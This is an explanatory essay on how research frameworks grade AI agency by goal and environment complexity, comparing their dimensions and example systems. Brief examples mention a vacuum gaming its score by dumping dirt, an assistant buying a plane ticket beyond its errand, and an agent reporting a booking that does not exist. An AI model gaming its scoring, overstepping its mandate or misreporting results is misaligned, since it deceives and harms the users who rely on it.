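# Goal and environment complexity as a criterion of agency in AI systems

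## What makes one AI system more agentic than another?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word in AI research back to a 1973 paper, and researchers have disagreed for most of the time since then about which systems it describes. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that two leading commercial developers still use different definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use.

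Many researchers now ask how *agentic* a system is instead of looking for a line between agents and everything else. Among other criteria, they usually consider a system more agentic if it can pursue longer and more complex goals, or pursue its goals in more open and unpredictable environments.

Most people would find these three systems increasingly agentic: a text classifier that sorts messages into "law" and "programming", a chatbot that gives travel advice, and an agent told to organise a conference over the next six months. They don't need a theory to rank them, but explaining the ranking is harder.

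### Perceiving and acting

The usual starting point is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The environment is whatever lies outside the system and interacts with it. A percept is what the sensors deliver at a given moment. Actuators are the means of action, such as a robot's motors or a program's ability to write files and send data over a network.

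In this scheme a function describes everything the agent does:

f : P* → A

Here P* is the set of all possible histories of percepts and A is the set of available actions. Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One possible function is "if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square". In principle one could write any such function as a table with a row for each history, but even this toy world has four possible percepts, so there are 4ⁿ histories of length n, or more than a million for ten steps.

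The goal is expressed as a performance measure, a rule for scoring the sequence of states the environment goes through. Russell and Norvig stress that this rule should score the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its own work. They warn that a vacuum cleaner earning points for each bit of dirt it picks up can score best by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning again. Awarding points for a clean floor instead removes that incentive.

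All of this carries over to the classifier, the chatbot and the conference agent, and to a thermostat too:

| System | Perceives | Acts by | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Switching the heating on or off | A room near the set temperature |
| Text classifier | One message | Attaching one of two labels | Correct labels |
| Travel chatbot | The conversation so far | Writing a reply | Useful advice |
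| Conference agent | Emails, web pages, calendars, invoices | Writing to people, booking, paying, rescheduling | A conference that happens on the date and within the budget |

### The thermostat problem

The definition fits every row of that table equally well, so it cannot distinguish between them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Agents That Matter* that a thermostat would count as an agent in the traditional sense, and lecture slides for Russell and Norvig's chapter *Intelligent Agents* list thermostats next to humans and robots. A device with one switch therefore gets the same label as a system that could run a factory without a human manager, setting production schedules and managing inventory.

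Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if the environment is whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output, then every program is an agent. They proposed a stricter definition, on which an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it will sense later. A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and after each run it sits idle until somebody calls it again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that corrected text as a person typed might pass.

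A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent because it runs continuously and the heat it switches on changes the temperature it reads next. They accepted this result and placed the thermostat at the low end of agents, with humans at the high end.

The stricter test sorts the other systems oddly. A simple thermostat counts as an agent, but the text classifier, though trained on a large library of documents, fails because labelling one message has no effect on the next. The travel chatbot is a borderline case because its replies shape what the user asks next. The conference agent passes easily, which puts it in the same class as the thermostat. The test is a reasonable way to identify feedback between action and perception, but it does little to show how the conference agent differs from the thermostat.

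Russell and Norvig offer the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a test that separates agents from non-agents. They write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this wouldn't help anyone understand calculators. They come close to a graded view of agency when they place engineered artefacts along a spectrum, with AI at the end where systems have significant computing resources and their environments require nontrivial decisions.

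Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of decisions the observer has made about what counts. They start from four conditions for agency: a boundary around the system, actions that originate inside it, a goal, and behaviour that adapts in light of the goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on one of these decisions. For example, an observer can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, unless the observer has already decided which goals are meaningful. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. If they are right, scores for agency depend on the frame just as yes-or-no verdicts do, and anyone who grades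 systems should state which properties the grades measure.

### Thresholds and degrees

One way to exclude thermostats is to set a stricter standard for agency. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a minimum for agenthood that a thermostat doesn't meet, because it uses its setpoint only for comparison with the current temperature. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) attributes the thermostat's shortfall to its lack of an internal process for evaluating alternatives, since it merely reacts. On that view, behaviour alone isn't enough to determine whether something is an agent.

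A higher bar for agency excludes the thermostat, but it doesn't distinguish between the systems above it, and those differences matter most to people who build or regulate AI. The more popular response is therefore to treat agency as graded. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024), a workshop report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, treats being agentic as a cluster of properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists characteristics associated with "increasing agency" rather than giving a yes-or-no definition. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, finds no clear line between agents and other systems. It defines *agenticness*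 as the extent to which a system can achieve complex goals in complex environments, adapting as it goes and with little direct human oversight.

Bent combines the two responses. To count as an agent, a system must change its environment in a measurable way, pursue goals by planning over several steps, and keep track of state between interactions. Bent then places the systems that qualify on graded dimensions. A basic travel chatbot does not qualify and gets no grade, whereas Shavit and colleagues would give it a low one. The choice of approach matters for systems at the bottom of the scale, but it does not affect the comparison between a personal assistant and the conference agent, provided both meet Bent's minimum.

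Treating agency as a matter of degree also makes it less important whether a thermostat counts as an agent. It can still be called one, because the label no longer conveys much. A thermostat runs unattended and switches the heating itself, so it scores some points for working without supervision, but it scores almost nothing for the complexity of its goal or environment.

The scale has several dimensions because a system can do well on one and badly on another. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, many of which work for long periods without an operator but only inside the factory, where their actions affect only the product. They describe such robots as autonomous but without agency. A robot of this kind needs less human involvement than the travel chatbot but handles a far smaller range of requests. The question of which is more agentic overall may have no good answer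 unless one decides how to weigh the dimensions. The conference agent and the chatbot are easier to compare, since the conference agent is ahead on nearly all of them.

### Goals and surroundings

Goal complexity and environment complexity are two of the dimensions along which one AI system can be more agentic than another. Frameworks usually list them with two others, the ability to plan and adapt and the ability to work without supervision, but differ somewhat in where they draw the boundaries between dimensions.

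A system has greater goal complexity if it can pursue goals that take longer, have more parts, are more constrained or vary more widely. The text classifier has one goal, which takes one step and has two possible outcomes. Shavit and colleagues use a nearly identical classifier as their example of low goal complexity and contrast it with a system that can answer legal and programming questions rather than only classify them. The travel chatbot handles more varied requests, from visa rules to a week in Lisbon, but each request is over once it has replied. Organising the conference is a different kind of goal because its parts depend on one another. Invitations need an address, so the venue must be chosen first. The programme depends on which speakers accept, and the catering depends on registrations that arrive late. Everything also has to fit a budget and a date.

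Chan and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for giving a system a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it. They illustrate it with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system does all of this when given only the topic.

Environment complexity concerns how many states and actions a setting allows and how hard it is to predict what happens next. The classifier handles each message separately, and nothing carries over to the next. The chatbot's users may ask anything, though it can respond only with text. The conference agent has to cope with a hotel that closes in the fourth month, a keynote speaker who falls ill, and suppliers who answer late or never. This environment is open because no planner could list all such events beforehand. *Agency as a New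 Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes openness from mere unpredictability, which any distributed computer system has to face. In an open environment, the agent must also interpret what it comes across, without a complete model of the task that specifies what is relevant. For example, if the venue writes that it "may need to revisit the arrangements", the agent has to judge whether that could be a formality or the first sign of a cancellation.

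The complexity of an environment depends little on whether it is physical. Russell and Norvig describe a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt, where the lighting is constant, only known parts come past, and the robot can only accept or reject them. They consider this physical environment simple, but judge that the complexity of the internet rivals that of the physical world.

A task's goal and its environment can also differ in complexity. Beating a chess champion is a hard goal in a small environment with fixed rules, while delivering a letter by hand across a city is a simple goal in a messy environment. In practice, the two kinds of complexity often increase together, partly because the environment has more time to change when a goal takes six months to achieve.

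A more ambitious request does not raise a system's goal complexity. If a user tells the travel chatbot to organise a conference, it will only produce a checklist. Even a system with the right tools may fail at a modest goal. At the May 2024 workshop behind their report, Toner and colleagues asked an early commercial agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

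### From language model to agent

The travel chatbot and the conference agent could run on the same language model. By itself, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a scaffold, the software around the model, gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for tools such as a memory, a computer interface or a web browser, and the code that connects them to the model.

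The scaffold puts the goal and the current situation into a prompt. The model replies with text that names a next step, such as opening a hotel's booking page. The scaffold converts this text into a command for a browser or another program, runs it, and puts the result into the next prompt. This loop repeats until the system reaches the goal or gets stuck. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the results are percepts and the commands are actions. According to Toner and colleagues, open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI started the current wave of these systems in 2023. They made too many errors to be useful, but they showed that the gap between writing text and taking actions might be much smaller than people had assumed.

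Agenticness therefore belongs to the whole system. A developer can raise it without changing the model, by adding a browser or a longer memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, likewise treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and the scaffold working together. The guide also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has brought about. A flight-booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Russell and Norvig's rule about scoring the environment applies here.

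### What agenticness does not imply

A high score on these scales does not imply consciousness, self-motivation, or moral patienthood (having interests that count morally), all of which Shavit and colleagues explicitly distinguish from agenticness. Nor does agenticness require a body or a human-like appearance. The conference agent works through email and web forms and did not choose to hold a conference, yet it is far more agentic than most robots. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, likewise do not require human-like mental states. For example, a robot may find its way around a room without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. Bent avoids the word "agency" altogether because it has so many philosophical and sociological associations.

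Moral responsibility is more contested. Some critics object that calling software an agent draws attention away from the people who built it, and a few describe AI agency as a myth that hides human agency. Chan and colleagues share this worry but reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that people who believe software can never have agency will not notice when they are handing their own over to it. They also argue that attributing agency to a system does not shift any moral responsibility onto it. They compare this to employment, where a court can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring after an employee causes harm.

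Shavit and colleagues want at least one human entity (a person, company or other legal body) to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes. In their example, a user outside Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept the authority to buy things, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues do not count the assistant among the parties that might share the blame, and they make no firm proposal for dividing it.

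## How do agency frameworks define complex goals and complex environments?

Graded accounts of agents are older than language models. Bent credits the first to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one in 1995. Under the weak notion, an agent acts on its own, interacts with other agents, responds promptly to events and takes the initiative. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as belief, intention and obligation. A system could meet either one with a simple goal in a simple environment. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers made the complexity of goals and environments a criterion in a series of frameworks. These frameworks share a general idea but differ in where they set the boundaries between dimensions, which can change which of two systems ranks as more agentic.

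### Delegation, difficulty and openness

Chan and colleagues explain their four characteristics using principal–agent theory, the economic study of delegation. A principal gives an agent a task without saying how to do it, which corresponds to underspecification. The agent then acts on the principal's behalf, and directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a human in between. Long-term planning is the degree to which a system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions far into the future. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.

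Chan and colleagues mention open-ended environments when they describe the systems they have in mind, but none of their four characteristics is about the environment.

Shavit and colleagues treat the complexity of the environment as its own dimension of agency. In their framework, an environment is more complex if it spans several domains, involves several parties, or requires the system to operate for a long time or use several external tools. For example, a program that plays any board game expertly can succeed in more environments than one that plays only chess. A goal is more complex if a human would find it harder to achieve, and a system also scores higher if it can achieve a wider range of goals. Requirements for reliability, speed and safety count as part of the goal, so booking a venue within the hour is more complex than booking one eventually. The other two dimensions are adaptability,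 which is how well a system reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances, and independent execution, which is how reliably it achieves its goals with little human intervention.

Difficulty for humans does not work well as a measure of complexity by itself. Most people find it hard to multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, but a pocket calculator does it instantly, and few people would call a calculator agentic. It scores low on agency only because it has a tiny range of goals and its environment consists of a few keys.

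Toner and colleagues state the criterion most directly. They describe more agentic systems as pursuing longer-term, more complex or more varied goals and operating effectively in more open-ended settings, while less agentic systems carry out individual, more explicitly defined tasks. They also treat two other traits as marks of agency. These are independent planning and adaptation, which is lowest in systems that follow step-by-step instructions, and direct action, which is lowest in systems that only give a human advice.

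In their survey of existing definitions, Kapoor and colleagues write that systems are more agentic the more complex the environment they operate in. Toner and colleagues' wording includes the word "effectively", but this one does not. Taken literally, it means that a developer can make a clumsy agent more agentic by connecting it to the open web. The agent in Toner and colleagues' example that reserved the wrong library book would count as more agentic because of its complex environment under Kapoor and colleagues' definition, but little or no more agentic under Toner and colleagues' own.

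Kapoor and colleagues put environment and goals together in one cluster of factors, user interface and supervision in a second, and system design in a third. Systems are more agentic in their design if they use tools, make plans, or let a language model decide what the program does next. Unlike the other frameworks' dimensions, the design cluster covers how engineers build a system as well as what it can do.

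Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of AI agents from computer science and drew four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They use efficacy, the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment, where Shavit et al. and Toner et al. use environment complexity. Generality is the ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks.

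*Nature* published a version of this framework in August 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, the four dimensions and the example systems are the same as in the 2025 preprint, but the definition of an AI agent has changed. The preprint defined AI agents as systems that act across multiple domains, while the *Nature* article requires only that they act in one or more domains. This removes an inconsistency, since two of the four example systems, a Go-playing program and a self-driving car, each work in a single domain.

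Bent's framework has five dimensions, each with a threshold, an intermediate and an advanced level. The environment scale mainly grades how flexibly the system itself can act. A robotic arm that picks up parts from predefined places is at the threshold because it has a fixed set of actions. A delivery robot that changes its path around obstacles is intermediate, and a household robot that could combine utensils to cook a new recipe would be advanced. On the goal scale, an inventory system that reorganises part of a warehouse when stock levels change is at the threshold. An intermediate system manages several interdependent goals, and an advanced one forms abstract goals, such as developing a student's critical thinking. The other three dimensions are autonomy, learning and adaptation, and temporal coherence, which is the ability to operate consistently over time by keeping track of state.

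### The same property under different headings

Because the frameworks divide agenticness differently, they often count the same property under different dimensions.

| Framework | Long time spans | Freedom to choose the method | Unexpected events | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Long-term planning | Underspecification | No dimension of its own | No dimension of its own |
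| Shavit and colleagues | Environmental complexity | Part of the overall definition | Adaptability | Goal complexity and environmental complexity |
| Toner and colleagues | Goal complexity | Independent planning and adaptation | Environment complexity; independent planning and adaptation | Goal complexity |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Environment and goals | Environment and goals | Environment and goals | Environment and goals |
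| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| Bent | Temporal coherence | Autonomy | Learning and adaptation; autonomy | No dimension of its own |

Suppose a developer gives the conference agent a better memory, so it can work for six months instead of two weeks. Under Shavit and colleagues' definitions, it can now handle a more complex environment. Toner and colleagues would say it has a more complex goal, Chan and colleagues that it plans over a longer term, and Bent that it has greater temporal coherence. All of them would call it more agentic, but the differences would matter for a rule that used only one dimension. A law for systems with high goal complexity, for example, might cover the improved agent under Toner and colleagues' definition but not under Shavit and colleagues'.

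Ambiguity is harder to classify than long time spans, partly because people call a request "underspecified" when it leaves open either the method or part of the goal. "Hold a two-day conference for 200 chemists in Lyon in June, for at most €80,000" is fairly clear about the goal but doesn't specify the method. "Do something to bring our field together" leaves the agent to work out what would count as success. Chan and colleagues use "underspecification" to refer to the method. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve the interpretation of underspecified objectives for their highest level of goal complexity, which none of their four example systems reaches.

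*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, instead puts the handling of under-specified instructions under generality. It requires this ability of every product it includes, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place it beyond all their examples. The two groups presumably have different degrees of ambiguity in mind, since guessing a missing date is much easier than deciding what a vague aim means, but their definitions do not distinguish between them.

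Frameworks also classify responses to unexpected events differently. If the conference hotel closes and an agent finds another, Shavit and colleagues would call this adaptability. Bent treats immediate recovery from a problem as autonomy, and reserves adaptation for improvements that help the system in future. Lassiter and Bent keep Bent's five dimensions but discuss resilience and adaptation under goal-directed behaviour, including cases where a disruption leaves the agent with no established policy and it has to make a new plan.

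How a framework treats the range of tasks most clearly affects how it ranks systems by goal complexity. 凤凰网's report gives two examples from the *Nature* article's discussion of generality. A system that managed the world's air traffic would have extremely complex goals in a single field, while a simple household assistant might do basic tasks in many areas of life. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would give the air-traffic system a higher score for goal complexity and the assistant a higher score for generality. Shavit and Toner and their colleagues count the variety of the assistant's tasks towards goal complexity, which narrows the gap in goal complexity between the two systems and might close it.

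### Levels of goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a goal to the exit of a maze. The goal is more complex if the maze is bigger, the path has more steps, each junction offers more choices, or the agent has to do several things in parallel. They add that some goals have parts that an agent must achieve in a particular order, and that some goals change with the environment. A goal is also more complex if it has several criteria to satisfy at once. For example, a search drone may have to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards. Constraints also add complexity, so "achieve X without letting Y happen" is more complex than "achieve X".

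They turn these ideas into six levels:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| GC.0, no goal | It pursues no goal, so it is not an agent |
| GC.1, minimal | Pursue a single goal in a fairly direct way |
| GC.2, low | Pursue a single goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions |
| GC.3, intermediate | Break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly |
| GC.4, high | Break a complex goal into many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves, and balance and sequence them |
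| GC.5, unbounded | Do all of the above, generate its own goal structures without limit, and interpret underspecified objectives |

The text classifier would be at GC.1, since it has one goal and reaches it in one step. The conference agent would be at GC.4 if it could reliably weigh the budget against the programme and book the venue before sending invitations. An agent that was only told to do these things would not qualify, because the levels describe what a system can do.

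The first five levels progress naturally from no goal to many interlocking ones. GC.5 adds something different, because a system could invent its own goals without being good at coordinating them, or interpret vague requests without inventing any goals. A travel chatbot interprets a little whenever a user asks for "somewhere warm", but on a cumulative scale this doesn't count unless the chatbot has also mastered every lower level. Shavit and colleagues generally think of agentic systems as pursuing goals that humans define, so they don't include self-generated goals in goal complexity.

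Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to quantify goal complexity, such as counting the steps in a plan, but they define the levels in words. 凤凰网 reports that the *Nature* article also lacks usable quantitative measures, and that researchers still have to test whether the divisions between levels are fine enough. Lassiter and Bent adopt the levels from GC.1 upwards for their survey. They are more critical of the parallel scale for generality, which runs from a single speciality (G.1) through a closely related set of tasks (G.2) and several different task domains (G.3) to all human cognitive tasks (G.5). Its lower levels require a system to "master" tasks, and Lassiter and Bent object that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not define mastery. They suggest borrowing a standard from behavioural research, where practitioners look at a learner's accuracy and how often the learner reaches it.

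### Does ChatGPT-3.5 have more complex goals than AlphaGo?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use their scales to draw up "agentic profiles" of four systems. AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go. ChatGPT-3.5 is a chatbot without tools, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a later language model that they assess with tools such as a browser. Waymo is a self-driving car. Autonomy runs from A.0 to A.5 on a scale that they adapted from the levels of driving automation, and efficacy runs from E.0 to E.5. The preprint gives these scores:

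| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |

Waymo scores highest on autonomy and efficacy but is less general than either language model. Because of comparisons like this, the *Nature* article, as 凤凰网 describes it, rejects ranking systems on a single scale from less to more agentic.

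The goal-complexity row is more surprising because it puts ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo, even though AlphaGo chooses long sequences of moves against an opponent and ChatGPT-3.5 replies to one message at a time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place AlphaGo at GC.2 because it has a single goal, to maximise its probability of winning, and cannot generate goals outside the game. They also note that Go has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe, and call this one of AlphaGo's most daunting challenges.

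They place ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3 because it responds sensibly to a range of complicated requests. However, GC.3 is meant for systems that can break a complex goal into subgoals, and they say ChatGPT-3.5 lacks the reasoning to do this when a goal is complex enough. The range of requests it can handle belongs under generality, where it already scores two levels higher than AlphaGo. If goal complexity and generality are analytically independent, as the *Nature* article maintains according to 凤凰网, range should not count towards both.

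One can defend ranking ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo on other grounds, if goal complexity refers to the structure of the goals that people can give a system. A user can ask ChatGPT-3.5 for a five-day itinerary with a budget and a packing list, which is a goal with several parts, while AlphaGo accepts no such request. But if goal complexity refers to how hard the goal is for a human, which is half of Shavit and colleagues' definition, AlphaGo ranks far higher. ChatGPT-3.5's higher score is also hard to accept as a judgement about how well it pursues complex goals, since it cannot carry out the itinerary and AlphaGo does win its games.

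The level also depends on how one describes the goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo GC.4 because they describe its main goal as safe transport to a destination, with route planning, obstacle avoidance and compliance with traffic rules as subgoals. One could describe a game of Go in a similar way, with surrounding territory, keeping groups of stones alive and deciding which ones to sacrifice as subgoals. AlphaGo's level, GC.2 or GC.4, would then depend on whether it represents these subgoals internally, which is not obvious from watching it play.

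### Efficacy measures consequences

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy by combining how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. A higher environment score in their framework does not mean that the surroundings are less predictable. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through humans who act on its output. In a physical environment, the system affects material things directly, and its actions may be irreversible.

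| Type of environment | System only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

A system's E score can differ greatly from the openness of its environment. Russell and Norvig's robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt has simple, predictable surroundings, but because it acts physically within tight limits, it would score E.3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with browser access. Toner and colleagues would rank Claude's environment much higher than the robot's, since the web has far more possible states and is much harder to predict. A program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II* would probably score E.1, like AlphaGo, however unpredictable its opponents, because its actions affect nothing outside the game.

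Goal complexity scores reflect some of the environment's unpredictability. Waymo is rated GC.4 partly because it adapts to changes in its environment in real time. A busy street can therefore raise its goal complexity score, even though its efficacy score reflects only how much the car can affect the street.

The three types of environment also don't cover every case well. An agent that sends a command directly to a bank's software may move real money without a human intermediary or contact with a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a financial system that executes trades worth millions, but it fits none of their three types well. They describe Claude as acting mainly in a mediated environment, though it can shape the world more directly through software commands. Toner and colleagues doubt there is a clear boundary between online and real-world action. They point out that a bot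 managing a shop's inventory could hire people through an online platform and have goods delivered.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's framework is meant to help regulators judge how much oversight a system needs, and efficacy suits that purpose. However, a high efficacy score is not evidence that an agent can handle open environments.

### Ladders of increasingly agentic systems

Toner and colleagues illustrate their criterion with sequences of systems, each more agentic than the one before. The first sequence goes from a simple chess engine such as Deep Blue to a system that plays several Atari games to one that plays *StarCraft II*. Toner and colleagues give all three a moderate score for direct action, because they choose their own moves but act only inside a game. They attribute most of the difference between the systems to the complexity of their goals and environments. They also give chess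 engines of the 1990s a lower score for independent planning, because programmers supplied them with a database of openings and endgames.

*StarCraft II* ranks above chess because its play is much less constrained, but the reason for ranking Atari above chess is less obvious. In the Atari game *Breakout*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks, and few people would consider this a more complex goal than checkmate. The Atari system ranks higher largely because it can play several games and has no database of openings to rely on. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, these are advantages in generality and perhaps autonomy, so their framework might not place the Atari system's goals above those of a chess engine.

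Toner and colleagues describe three systems in order of increasing agency. The first is a personal assistant that books flights and arranges meetings. It scores fairly high on direct action, but only moderately on planning and goal complexity. Its environment is more complex if it can use the internet freely than if it can use only a few dedicated booking services. The second system runs a stand-alone factory and ranks higher on planning, goal complexity and environment complexity. The third is an AI chief executive that sets a company's objectives, allocates its resources and negotiates with suppliers.

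The goals become more complex at each step, from a meeting to a production schedule to a whole business, but the environments may not. A factory with regular suppliers and a stable product could be more predictable than the open internet. An assistant with a browser would then face a more complex environment than the factory manager, who would have the more complex goal. Their ranking would depend on how much weight one gives to goals and to environments.

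The AI chief executive also differs in kind from the other two because it decides what the company should aim for, which resembles the self-generated goals of GC.5. Toner and colleagues do not treat setting goals as a separate property, so on their scale it is part of having a very complex goal.

Direct action changes much more across Toner and colleagues' ladder for cyberattacks. A chatbot that suggests hacking tactics has no effect until a human uses them. A system that wins a staged hacking contest acts by itself, but with a simpler goal and in a simplified setting. One that carries out a real intrusion from a single high-level instruction scores highly on all four characteristics. The contest system scores lower on direct action, although both systems choose and execute their own commands. Part of the score therefore reflects whether the target is real, much as in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's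 efficacy scale.

### Deciding which products count

Staufer and colleagues had to decide whether individual products were agentic enough to include in their index, whereas a ladder only requires judging which of two systems is more agentic. They started with 95 candidates and included 30: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser-based agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Each had to meet all four of their criteria for agency, as well as conditions on its impact and availability.

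Staufer and colleagues drew their agency criteria partly from Chan and colleagues and from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. In principle, goal complexity means that an agent can pursue a high-level goal such as "make money" by planning far ahead, dividing the goal into subgoals and making decisions that depend on one another. In practice, Staufer and colleagues required a product to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and to accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. A tool call is a single request from the model to another program, such as a request to run a search or add a calendar entry.

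This threshold is much easier to meet than making money. A travel assistant could meet it by searching for a flight, checking the user's calendar and booking a seat. The conference agent and an AI chief executive would also meet it. The threshold can therefore exclude systems that only talk, but it cannot rank the systems that meet it.

The number of tool calls also depends on how engineers design the tools. An agent that operates a website by clicking may need a dozen calls to book a room, while one with a dedicated booking tool needs one call to book the same room. A single call can even run a long program the agent has written. Counting calls therefore measures something close to what Kapoor and colleagues list under system design.

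The Index barely addresses environment complexity. Its closest criterion is environmental interaction, which requires a product to have write access to a computer and the ability to choose its tools. An agent that edits files in one folder could meet this requirement, and so could one that negotiates with strangers online. The criterion covers whether a system can change its environment but not how predictable that environment is.

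Staufer and colleagues relied on documentation, websites, demos and correspondence with developers, and ran no experiments to test the agents. Their judgment of whether a product "reliably" makes three calls therefore depends largely on public descriptions of it. Many of the business platforms let users lay out triggers and actions on a visual canvas before the agent starts, which brings them closer to the pre-specified instructions at the low end of Toner and colleagues' planning scale. Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable agent that a user could readily configure on each platform, so an ordinary customer's agent may be considerably less agentic than the one in the Index.

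Finally, the Index includes only general-purpose products. Claude Code, a programming agent, qualifies because people can use the code it writes to do other kinds of work, but tools that only help with coding do not. A Waymo car would fail this condition despite its GC.4 rating, while a general assistant that can make three tool calls could qualify.

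## Why would harder goals and surroundings be a sign of more agency?

The frameworks mostly define agenticness by complex goals and environments without explaining what either has to do with agency. A critic could say that this measures usefulness rather than agency. Philosophers and biologists have given several reasons to think that complexity and agency are connected, though mostly with animals and simple machines in mind. Their arguments support different parts of the criterion, and some support less of it than they seem to.

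### When a rule stops being enough

The one-line rule that Russell and Norvig's two-square vacuum cleaner follows is enough to predict what it will do. Adding that the machine wants clean floors doesn't improve the prediction. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) was interested in cases where nobody has such a rule.

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can calculate it from the thing's physical make-up. One can assume the thing will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Or one can take what he called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In his view, if one can reliably predict much of a thing's behaviour this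 way, it has beliefs in the fullest sense.

Dennett himself raises the objection that this seems far too generous. One could describe the lectern in his lecture room as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to remain there, which would correctly predict that it stays put. He excludes the lectern because everyone already knew that it would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. By contrast, assuming that a chess player wants to win narrows the options a great deal, because a typical position allows very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering.

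His best-known example starts with an ordinary thermostat, which he grants about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He then takes most of this back, because the device has no concept of heat or boilers, and the same mechanism, connected to different inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

Next he adds connections to the world. The thermostat gets an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without a change in its internal organisation, until it is hard to imagine it regulating anything except the temperature of a room.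 By then Dennett is willing to say it has beliefs about heat and about that particular room. He finds "no magic moment" in the transition, and the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though an enormous one.

The enriched thermostat has more to do than the plain one and deals with fuel dealers as well as a sensor, so the example comes close to the criterion. But the passage is about what makes an internal state a belief about something in particular. It supports a conclusion about agency only if one also accepts that being a rational agent amounts to being predictable as one.

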